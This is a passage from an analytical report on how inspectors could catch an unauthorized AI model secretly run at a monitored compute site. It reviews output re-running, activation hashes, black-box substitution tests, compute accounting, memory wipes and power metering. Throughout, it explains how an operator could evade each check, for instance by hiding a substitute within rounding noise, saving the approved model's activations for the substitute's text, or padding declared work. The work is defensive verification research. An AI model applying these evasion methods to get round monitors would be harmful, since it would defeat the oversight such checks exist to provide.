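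They then suggested a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. This is about one and a half times what the text needs but about a hundredth of what even the reduced form of training needs, so a training run that depended on these links would take roughly 100 times as long. They also considered an operator who divides one very large model's layers among the pods. Only about 12.5 tokens per second could then pass between pods, or 1,250 if the operator compressed the data a hundredfold, compared with the 2.6 million per second that Llama's training processed.

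The limit causes practical problems. Loading Llama's weights into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that opened a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might not work. A government could also restore the fast links quickly if it left the agreement.

Newer pods also produce more text. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs produce 385,000 tokens per second, which scales to 192,500 for 128 GPUs. Even at 17 bits each, those tokens would need 3.3 megabits per second. Scher and Thiergart present their limit as an illustration, and inspectors would have to revise it as hardware and training methods changed.

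None of this affects a model that fits inside one pod. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, some of the best models fitted on about ten chips. B could run in any of the roughly 78 pods of this size at the hypothetical site, and its answers would need no more capacity than A's. B's whole 2% share would occupy less than two pods. If B's weights weren't already in the pod, the slow links could delay their delivery, but someone would have to check every file that arrived while the fast connection was open.

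Smaller pods could keep out a larger model. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit on eight H100s at 16 bits per weight, so a site with pods of four could not run it efficiently at that precision. But the same pods would also exclude an authorized model of that size, and they would not keep out a model B that was no larger than model A.

Limits on links may not restrain training much either. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that, on their own, they might hardly slow it with current methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. The essay lists three additions, any one of which would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms:

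- accounting for more than 95% of the site's computation
- erasing the chips' memory every few minutes
- re-running outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data

The essay estimates that these measures would gain at least a year, unless AI speeds up the search for ways around them. All of the measures require technology that was still in development, so link limits may not substitute for the finer checks.

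### Starting with inference alone

Governments could also ban training at monitored sites and allow only approved models to run there. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes the checks this would require. Inspectors would re-run samples or demand zero-knowledge proofs, and try to account for undeclared computation. This is the most relevant kind of verification for finding a model that isn't on the approved list.

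According to Lui, interest in inference-only verification is growing, and *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends it as the first step, followed by verified training. Lui agrees that inference-only checks could support a coordinated worldwide pause on training. Verifying training, for example by confirming that no run exceeds an agreed amount of computing, is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference alone. If governments could verify only inference, monitored sites would have to stop training altogether, and a government that refused to do so would have no verifiable agreement to sign. Lui does not, however, call inference-only checks useless or urge researchers to turn to training at once.

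Supporters of starting with inference answer that the checks don't all have to be ready at once. A comment under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's plan, suggests verifying inference first and auditing new models after their training until inspectors can verify the training itself. This order would also help in the search for B, because the list of permitted models can stay fixed while training is banned. After that, inspectors have to keep deciding which new weights to add.

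By December 2026, the AI Futures Project wanted a pause before any of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international agreement such as Plan A or Plan S. It responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

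### How good the finer checks have to be

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, published a few weeks earlier, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI that leaves the chips running needs verified accounts of how companies use their computing power. Without them, a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody was effectively monitoring.

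Dean and Larsen (2026) describe such accounts in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log the chip-hours of every job and, for inference, the model and the number of tokens. It would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That might be enough to show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to serving customers, but it could miss B's 2%, which is only a third of the error.

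Supporters of finer checks reply that a check can be useful without being perfect. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which presents Cankaya's design, inspectors need assurance that they would very probably catch any cheating large enough to matter. A government that slowed its training to deceive a power meter would also have to get past the taps and the re-runs for as long as the training lasted. Scher and Thiergart's objections to individual methods are therefore weaker against a site that combines several.

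This reply is more convincing for training than for B. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, which gives inspectors many chances to notice it, and a small amount of hidden training gains the operator little. If B's danger lies in a single answer, such as instructions for a weapon, it might need only a few chips for a few days. A government that could not tolerate even one such answer could be sure of preventing it at that site only by cutting the power.

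## Can a re-run tell the authorized model from a substitute?

Cankaya's plan for network taps works only if inspectors can rerun a recorded question through model A and tell whether A produced the recorded answer. This is difficult because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* compared answers from several commercial services with answers from its own copies of the same models. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, which should have removed all randomness, but across 100 questions the answers never matched exactly. The paper concluded that exact matching was unreliable and suggested trusted execution environments instead.

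If honest operators can't reproduce their own answers, inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches, and a dishonest operator can try to hide a substitute within that tolerance. The case for taps therefore depends on how small the tolerance can be.

### Why the same model gives different answers

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Most services then choose the next token partly at random, favoring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed and the settings can repeat the draw.

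Rounding is harder to repeat. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are the even ones. A chip that computes 257 has to round it, and the usual rule gives 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Chips usually keep long sums in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

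A GPU adds up thousands of products to get a single number inside a model. It splits the sum into pieces and works on them in parallel. The split depends on the software version, how many GPUs share the model, and how many requests are in the batch, so the last digits of a result can depend on how busy the server was. Different types of chip also add numbers in different orders within their circuits, which can change the last digits too.

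These errors usually don't change which token the model picks. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts for a token can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

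Inspectors can keep one swapped token from spoiling the whole comparison by giving A the recorded question and answer together, rather than asking it to write a new answer. In a single pass, A computes its scores at every position from the recorded text up to that point. A swapped token then counts as one mismatch and has little effect on later positions. This also uses less computing power, because a model often processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates new text.

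### Scoring each token with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how common inference software makes its random choices. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If token i has the score ℓᵢ and the random number gᵢ, and the temperature is T, its total is:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

An inspector who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers and compute every total. The inspector then measures the gap between the highest total and the total of the recorded token. Suppose "river" has the highest total at 7.31, "stream" has 7.30, and "bank" has 4.1. If the operator recorded "stream", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If the operator recorded "bank", the gap is about 3.2, which rounding seldom causes. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens had a gap of zero.

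A few odd tokens are weak evidence, so inspectors cap the largest gaps and then average the gaps over a batch of tokens. They compare this average with the range they have measured in honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,000 prompts. The honest runs used two types of NVIDIA chip (A100 and H200), one or four chips at a time, and two inference programs. The dishonest runs changed one thing each:

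- weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16
- an 8-bit cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0
- the wrong seed

The team also simulated a bug that chose 1% of tokens from the model's top 2 or top 32 without regard to their scores.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest model to check. The table shows how well Token-DiFR separated that model's honest batches from its altered ones when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest batches. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

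| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Detecting small changes takes large batches of tokens because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Even batches of that size did not reveal the higher temperature in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several types of hardware. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough. Missing a small change in temperature matters little when checking for a substitute, because the authorized model is still running.

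The results also depend on which inference software counts as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two inference programs produced gaps about as large as the 8-bit cache did. The team left that program out of its main results for this model because accepting it would have meant accepting the 8-bit cache too. Inspectors and operators would therefore have to agree on approved software before the first audit.

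None of these experiments replaced A with a completely different model. A different model's tokens should differ from A's far more often than a compressed copy's do, so a few hundred tokens would probably be enough to detect it. But inspectors would have to score each answer separately, because if one answer in 50 came from B, an average over 10,000 tokens from many answers would mostly reflect A's output.

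Token-DiFR is harder to fool than checks that measure only how likely the claimed model was to produce an answer. An operator can adjust the substitute's temperature until its answers are, on average, as likely under A as A's own. In the team's tests, this adjustment left the simpler check little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR remained accurate. The seed must be fixed before the answer is generated, for example by a rule that derives it from the request's number. Otherwise an operator could search for a seed that made a short answer from B look like A's.

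Some services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check this but have not tested it. Their method would require the operator to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token from the large model.

### Comparing the model's internal values

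Token-DiFR can't detect small differences in the calculation behind a token when the operator and the inspector get the same token. The team's second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. Modern models have at least 4,096 of these per token at each layer, too many to store for every answer, so the operator compresses them to a handful of numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix known to both sides. Sets of activations that were far apart remain far apart after compression. Later, the inspector runs A on the recorded text, compresses its activations in the same way and measures the distance between the two compressed sets.

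Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues say that a single token can be enough. Detecting the 8-bit cache in Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 16 to 20 tokens. Detecting the 8-bit cache reliably required storing less than half a byte per token when the operator and inspector both used H200s, and about 7 bytes per token when the operator used A100s instead.

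Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect had already proposed a similar check in *TOPLOC* (2025). TOPLOC uses a "locality-sensitive" hash of the activations, which lets inspectors measure how close two sets of values are. An ordinary hash would be useless because one rounding error would change it completely. Every 32 tokens, TOPLOC takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, since rounding affects large values least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each consisting of a value and its position. The polynomial takes 258 bytes to store, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of values. Inspectors compute A's values for the same text and check whether they lie close enough to the polynomial.

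TOPLOC made no errors in its tests. Across 2,000 prompts and four models, it accepted every answer from the claimed model and rejected every answer from the other three. It also detected hidden instructions, such as one to always praise tacos. It accepted honest answers across different GPUs and attention software.

These tests were easier than DiFR's because a different model changes the activations much more than slight compression does. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations, and thought the check might be reliable only on matching hardware and software. They didn't test compressed caches. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses changes as small as quantization.

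Both activation checks have a more serious gap. Model B could write the answer, and the operator could then run A once over B's text and save A's activations. The inspectors would find a perfect match, because the saved activations are A's for that text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a record proves that someone could reconstruct the activations, not that the model generated the text. Ong and colleagues describe the same trick, in which a model that needs little compute writes the text and one that needs more only computes the hashes.

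As with cryptographic proofs, the extra computing needed to run A as well may not deter an operator who wants B's abilities. Activation records therefore can't rule out B on their own. They must be combined with a check like Token-DiFR, which tests whether A, with the agreed seed, would have picked the words in the output. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both where the stakes are highest.

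### Reproducing an answer to the last bit

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that inspectors can require exact matches. Cankaya ran ordinary inference software on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU without turning on the special settings for repeatable results. Repeated runs under the same conditions matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type rented from different companies.

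The only real randomness came from "atomic" operations, which let parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these operations only in some software for models with weights stored as integers. For one such model, switching to other software removed the randomness.

To make exact re-runs possible, the operator would have to log five things:

1. The type of chip.
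2. The exact weights, in the form that the site serves.
3. How the site divides the model among its chips, for both prefill and decoding.
4. The versions of all the software, including any custom code.
5. The number of requests in the batch at each step.

The first four seldom change, and the fifth is usually one whole number per step. If the software mixes prefill and decoding in one batch, the operator also has to log each request's phase and length. The operator would not have to reveal the text of the other requests for the re-run, because it does not affect the result. Inspectors also need the seed and the sampling settings, which Cankaya leaves off the list because they do not affect rounding.

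A re-run doesn't need the same hardware as the original run. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of a GPU. For one of the two main types of block in Qwen3-4B, a small model, it matched every intermediate number from A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. It also reproduced the more complicated attention calculations for a 4,000-token text, matching all 71 million numbers compared.

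This could help in the auditing room, where inspectors may have no accelerators they trust. Suppose they re-run 3,200 texts a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic alone would occupy about three server processors, and that imitating the GPU's order of addition would require at least ten times as many. A few dozen processors might therefore be enough.

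The imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects it could, because these models use the same basic operations, and the repeatability tests on real GPUs did include several of them. All the experiments used NVIDIA chips. Chips from other makers would need their own measurements, though researchers have already made some for AMD chips.

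Exact replay makes rounding useful evidence, because a dishonest operator can't dismiss a mismatch as noise and the last digits show which hardware and software ran the computation. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It used specially written prompts and identified the inference program, the attention software and the type of chip from the text of the answers alone.

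### Software that always adds in the same order

Operators could instead use batch-invariant software, which gives a request the same result however many others are in the batch. They would then not have to log the batch size, but inspectors could no longer detect a false batch size from the output.

Existing repeatable modes don't always reproduce results exactly. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of the serving programs vLLM and SGLang by comparing token scores bit by bit. Both modes repeated Llama 3.1 8B perfectly with one kind of attention software, but every version the researchers tried had mismatches with Gemma 3 4B.

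One of their tests compared the scores from generating an answer token by token with those from a single pass over the finished text. For Gemma in the repeatable modes, the two sets of scores matched in only 3 to 192 of 384 comparisons, depending on the software. Inspectors who wanted an exact match would therefore have to repeat the generation token by token, which is slower than a single pass.

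Qin and colleagues built a program, Vosti, to solve this. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. They also showed with computer-checked proofs that scheduling and batching cannot change its scores, given certain assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Vosti decodes 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than ordinary serving.

Estimates of the cost of repeatable software vary widely:

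- Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early version from the company Thinking Machines Lab.
- *LLM-42* (2026) measured a fall of 56% when a single request that needed repeatable output forced all 11 requests in its batch onto slower software.
- *EigenAI* (2026) reports matrix multiplication at 95–99% of normal speed and answers that take only about 1.8% longer.
- *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of each calculation constant instead of replacing the underlying software, and serves 15–324% more tokens than batch-invariant methods.

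The Chinese developer DeepSeek says its V4 models use batch-invariant software with minimal overhead. An operator of a large site could therefore probably produce repeatable output efficiently, but it might have to rewrite some of its serving software. Cankaya's logging method avoids that rewrite, as long as the operator records the batch sizes correctly.

### Testing the service from outside

Customers can't see seeds, activations or batch sizes, so they can only send questions and study the answers. Researchers have developed many such tests for services that resell access to models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the services offering Llama models differed from the published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers and found signs that some of their services made false claims about their models.

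These tests can work well when the substitute is a different model and answers every request. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five simple questions, such as choosing a random number from a set. Models differ in how often they give each answer, so the inspector asks each question 50 times and compares the pattern of answers with the real model's. The team tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 recent models with another. For the four claimed models they studied in most detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents.

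*KBF* (2026) tests a service with questions about facts at the edge of the claimed model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments with no false alarms, and found that 7 of 28 real resold services did not match the model they advertised. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) considers a provider that switches models mid-conversation. Its audit detected 81% of these switches with closed models and 90–100% with models the researchers ran themselves.

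Detection is harder if the substitute answers only some requests. *API-TAIL* scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the service's apparent temperature, and counts the answers that still look unusual. With 200 requests, it detected a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected nothing in the settings where they were also run.

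Even *API-TAIL* almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model served on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, it detected this substitute 0% of the time when the substitute wrote 10% of the answers, and 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. If model B wrote 2% of the answers at the invented site, a sample of 200 answers would contain only about four from model B.

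Close copies of a model are the hardest substitutes to detect because they assign nearly the same probabilities to the same words. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained text classifiers to distinguish models from their own 8-bit copies. They were right 49–52% of the time, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time. A statistical comparison of answers also did no better than chance when the 8-bit copy wrote only 20% of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected changes in precision for some models but not others.

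A fine-tuned copy might differ from A only on certain subjects, and a tester who never asks about them would see no difference. More sensitive tests, however, can wrongly fail an honest service. Miao and colleagues found that for some models even a small change in settings, such as a different system prompt, could cause this.

Outside tests are cheap enough for a regulator to run every day, and they could catch a careless reseller. But Baker and colleagues pointed out that an operator might recognize the test questions, and that the tests miss models kept off the public service. A larger sample can't give testers access to those models. Miao and colleagues add that their audit checks how a service behaves, not which weights it uses.

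These statistics would be more useful to inspectors if applied to recorded traffic. The sample would consist of real customers' requests, so the operator could not treat test questions differently. *API-TAIL* needs only the text and the claimed model's weights, both of which would be available in the auditing room, so it could serve as a fallback for answers whose seed nobody saved. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a simpler check without the seed needs 5 to 10 times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization.

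### Close copies and missing records

With access to a model's scores, inspectors can distinguish it from even very close copies. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured the total difference between two sets of scores that models gave after short sequences of tokens. Ordinary GPU noise produced a difference of at most about 11. One step of fine-tuning on a single example produced at least 471, and 8-bit weights produced at least 3,499. Both were more than 40 times the noise, though the models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

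As with activations, the operator could still save A's scores for text that B wrote, so inspectors have to rely on the words themselves. A fine-tuned copy of A would often choose the same words as A, and those answers would pass even an exact re-run. But in those cases the customer received the answer that A would have given. An operator's main reason to run an unauthorized model is to get answers that A would not give, and a re-run with the agreed seed should flag those if inspectors select them for checking.

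Cankaya's plan is therefore fairly well supported for checking the answers in the log. If inspectors have A's weights, a seed fixed in advance and an accurate record of the settings, an operator could hardly pass off a long answer from B as A's. There is still little evidence for the largest models. DiFR's tests stopped at 30 billion parameters, TOPLOC's at 70 billion and Cankaya's imitation program at 4 billion. None of these teams tested Token-DiFR or exact replay on a fine-tuned copy built to deceive inspectors.

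Even exact re-runs can't reveal jobs that neither the log nor a tap recorded. Inspectors would have to look for those jobs in the site's use of chip time, memory and power.

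## Can inspectors account for the site's remaining capacity?

Inspectors would use compute accounting to find unlogged runs of the unauthorized model B. They would add up the chip time that the declared jobs needed, subtract it from the chip time the site had, and check whether the remainder was large enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart describe the method as a way to rule out large training runs, which would leave a lot of chip time unaccounted for. B uses only 2% of the hypothetical site's chip time, so the accounting error would have to be less than 2% of the site's total.

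### Declared tokens and possible tokens

Suppose inspectors have timed model A at 1,500 tokens per second on each accelerator, which is close to Cankaya's estimate for a busy pod. In one day, 10,000 accelerators could produce:

1,500 × 10,000 × 86,400 ≈ 1.30 trillion tokens

If the operator declares 1.27 trillion tokens, about 26 billion are unaccounted for, which is as many as 200 accelerators produce in a day. At a site whose chips are never idle, that gap would be good evidence of B.

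Most sites have idle chips because customers send more requests at some hours than at others. Suppose demand keeps the hypothetical site 70% busy on average. The operator then declares about 0.91 trillion tokens, and 30% of the capacity is unused. Running B in the quiet hours lowers the true idle share to 28% but doesn't change the declared total, so inspectors who have only the token count still calculate 30%. Honest operators can leave a lot of capacity unused, as Alibaba's model marketplace did.

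The figure of 1,500 tokens per second is also uncertain. A chip's speed depends on the length of the prompts, the number of requests in each batch and the software. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) cites measurements for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on the order of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU "or lower", depending on the hardware configuration. Inspectors therefore have to measure the speed on site, with the operator's software, rather than take it from a table. An operator who wants spare capacity for B has a reason to make that test run slowly.

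Even an honest measurement goes out of date. If the operator later makes A 2% faster without reporting it, each chip produces about 1,531 tokens per second, and the site can deliver its full declared output in 98% of the day. That leaves each chip free to run B for the other 29 minutes, while the inspectors' accounts show no unused capacity. A 2% speed-up is small for serving software such as CoRun. Inspectors would need a new measurement after every update.

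Counting arithmetic operations instead of tokens doesn't solve the problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran a program that only multiplied matrices on an NVIDIA A100. It reached 247 trillion operations per second, while the published peak for 16-bit numbers is 312 trillion. Inspectors who relied on the published figure would find a fifth of the chip's capacity missing even though nobody had hidden anything. Hidden work might also use a faster number format. The A100's peak for 8-bit numbers is twice as high, so if declared 16-bit work fills a fraction h of the chip's capacity, the remaining time has room for hidden work equal to up to 2(1 − h) of the chip's 16-bit capacity. If h is 98%, that is 4%.

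Declared and actual work can differ for innocent reasons. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a company reports a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but its chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Speculative decoding should have a similar effect during inference, since the chips spend time on drafted tokens that the large model rejects.

An operator can exploit this uncertainty by overstating how much computation the declared jobs used. Baker and colleagues list three ways to do it. The operator could claim to have run the same job more often than it did. It could submit code with pointless calculations and then skip them. Or it could declare a model whose answers it can predict with less computation than the model itself needs. Baker and colleagues think the padded code would be the hardest to deal with.

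*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests a more careful accounting. An exact re-run can reveal the batch size, the software and how the operator divided the model among chips. Inspectors could then simulate how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic each declared job should have used, and compare the simulation with the tokens produced. This would explain why a chip with small batches produced few tokens while looking busy, but not what a chip did when it had no declared job.

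### Giving the chips something else to do

Inspectors could fill the idle time with work of their own. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested tasks designed for this. In one, the GPU searches for an input whose hash falls below a target, and a lower target makes the search longer. In another, it multiplies random matrices. A third is a long chain of squarings in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten it. The inspector sends fresh random numbers each time, checks the answer and records how long it took.

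A model running on the same chip slows the answers down. Monfared and colleagues ran the hash search on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-center GPU, alongside two language models. The model that used about 2 gigabytes of memory caused a moderate delay, and the model that used about 9 gigabytes caused a longer delay.

At the hypothetical site, though, A would be running too, so inspectors would have to know how much of the delay A should cause, which again depends on its uncertain speed. The tasks also use power and chip time around the clock, and Monfared and colleagues stress that the results are heuristic indicators, not proofs. I expect the tasks to work best on chips that the operator has declared idle, where any delay needs an explanation.

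### Timed questions about memory

B also needs somewhere to store its weights, and inspectors can test what a chip's memory contains. In a memory challenge, they request data from an unpredictable location in that memory and allow only enough time for the machine to read it. If the data is stored elsewhere, the reply arrives late.

According to Cankaya, a server typically reads its own main memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds, and reading it from a fast solid-state drive takes several. Random variation in timing on a well-tuned link ranges from tens of nanoseconds to the low hundreds, so the difference should be visible. As far as Cankaya knows, however, nobody has used timing over a network to distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's. Doing so might require one probe per server, which would be expensive.

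Such challenges can show that model A's weights are present, but not that model B is absent. To rule out B, inspectors would have to fill all the free space with random data, which can't be compressed, and then ask for pieces of it. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and A's weights take up 40. If the inspectors' data fills the other 40, B fits only if the operator removes some of A's weights or some of the random data, and the inspectors might ask for the missing piece next.

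This is hard to do while the site is working, because A needs much of that space for the intermediate results of customers' requests. With less space, the chip can handle fewer requests at once. Monfared and colleagues propose a lighter version, in which a block of random data stays in the GPU's memory and the GPU must answer questions at random moments by computing a hash that draws on many parts of the block. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory, every read crosses a slower connection, so the answer takes longer. The GPU can keep serving customers in the meantime. Inspectors would have to choose a block large enough that B can't fit in the remaining memory.

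The design has another weakness at a large site. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences to confirm that the right model of GPU answered, but they accept that this method doesn't distinguish between GPUs of the same model. An operator with 10,000 identical accelerators might use a spare to answer in place of the chip running B, unless the timing is precise enough to reveal the detour.

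### Wiping the memory

Inspectors could instead stop the machines from time to time and have the operator overwrite everything in memory. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments with this method at the engineering company Amodo Design. The inspector supplies a random starting value, the machine fills its memory with numbers computed from it, and the inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations. A machine that has kept B's weights doesn't have room for all the numbers, so it can't answer every request.

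The numbers must be slow to recompute, or the operator could discard them and rebuild each one when asked. Amodo's program therefore makes each number a hash of several earlier ones. In its tests, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for a reply, while rebuilding a missing number took at least 65,536 hashes. All the memory must be full at the same time, or the operator could move B's weights from one device to another to avoid the wipe.

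Filling the memory this way takes far more hashes than the memory can hold. For 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes), a single chain of dependent numbers would have required more than 2,000 hashes for each one kept and taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small sections cut the time to minutes. Scaling up from this result, samdorey estimates that filling all the memory in one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, except the disks, would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower to fill. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 megabytes per second when the team filled it, so filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

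A daily wipe of 43 minutes would use 3% of the site's chip time, which is more than B uses. Wiping the disks weekly instead would use about a seventh of that 3%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* discusses wiping every few minutes, which is far more often than either schedule.

Wipes make more sense as a way to start from a known state, as Cankaya suggested for pods with taps around them. B would then have to arrive past the taps or survive in whatever the wipe didn't reach. samdorey thinks the unwiped part could be less than one gibibyte, mostly taken up by the operating system and drivers. Even a full gibibyte would hold only about two billion four-bit weights. But the wipe has to include the disks, and inspectors have to be sure that nobody brings in another disk.

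### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could meter the power supply and check whether the declared jobs explain the total. The meter can be outside the machines, where the operator's software can't alter the reading. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work could escape this check, then used A100 GPUs to measure the quantities in that calculation.

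The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed price. Multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic uses less energy than 16-bit arithmetic. The operator can run its declared work as cheaply as possible, let inspectors assume a normal price, and spend the difference on B. If r is the energy per operation, the most hidden work that the energy allows is:

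hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead] ÷ r_hidden

The overhead is the power the chip draws without doing any declared work. It varied by about 41 watts, depending mainly on whether the chip was cold or had just finished a heavy job.

For 16-bit work on the A100, r ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The least energy-intensive hidden work used 0.51 picojoules per operation. If the declared jobs use 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second, the operator can save up to 143 watts on those jobs and 41 watts on overhead. Those 184 watts can power about 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations per second, 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. The chip has just enough time to run them in the 58% that the declared jobs leave free.

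That worst case may not be achievable. Kimpson and colleagues also built a real attack, with pairs of runs, one honest and one dishonest, that used the same total energy. The dishonest run hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

Inspectors can lower the limit if they know more about the site. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
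|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden work costs as much as the language-model layers in the tests | 7.1% |
| The chip was never cold during the measurement | 5.9% |

The lowest figure is almost three times B's share. Measuring the overhead directly would bring it down to about 3%, which is still too high. To reach 34%, inspectors also need to know the chip's clock speed, because a chip uses more energy per operation at higher voltages and speeds. Inspectors do not yet have a way to observe the clock that they could trust, and without one the limit stays near 100%, even with re-runs.

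These limits apply to one chip, with energy read from the chip's own counter instead of an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues give no limits for a whole site, where the operator can also choose how to spread the declared work across chips. Even among A100s of the same type, measured energy use differed by 2–3%, about as much as B would add.

### Recognizing the work from its current

Using only total energy discards most of what a sensor records. The current a GPU draws rises and falls many times a second, in patterns that depend on the job. In the hidden-training experiment introduced earlier, Kimpson tested whether inspectors could recognize declared work by its pattern and treat everything else as suspicious.

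Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, which senses current without touching the conductor, around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. A statistical model learned the patterns in five-second windows of this work, without seeing any examples of AI training. Separate recordings of declared work were used to set the threshold for flagging a window, and the system raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows crossed it.

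The prohibited work was training, run both openly and with five disguises. The operator could alternate training with inference, run the two as simultaneous processes, vary the timing of the training steps, pad those steps, or lower the chip's power limit. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training. On the main test day, training alternated with declared inference in 188 episodes, the shortest about five seconds long. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

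The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks because the chip ran inference for only 0.475 of those 8.8 hours. The one alarm came while the chip was idle. From so short a sample, the true rate while serving customers could be as high as about six alarms an hour, which inspectors might tolerate on one chip but not on 10,000.

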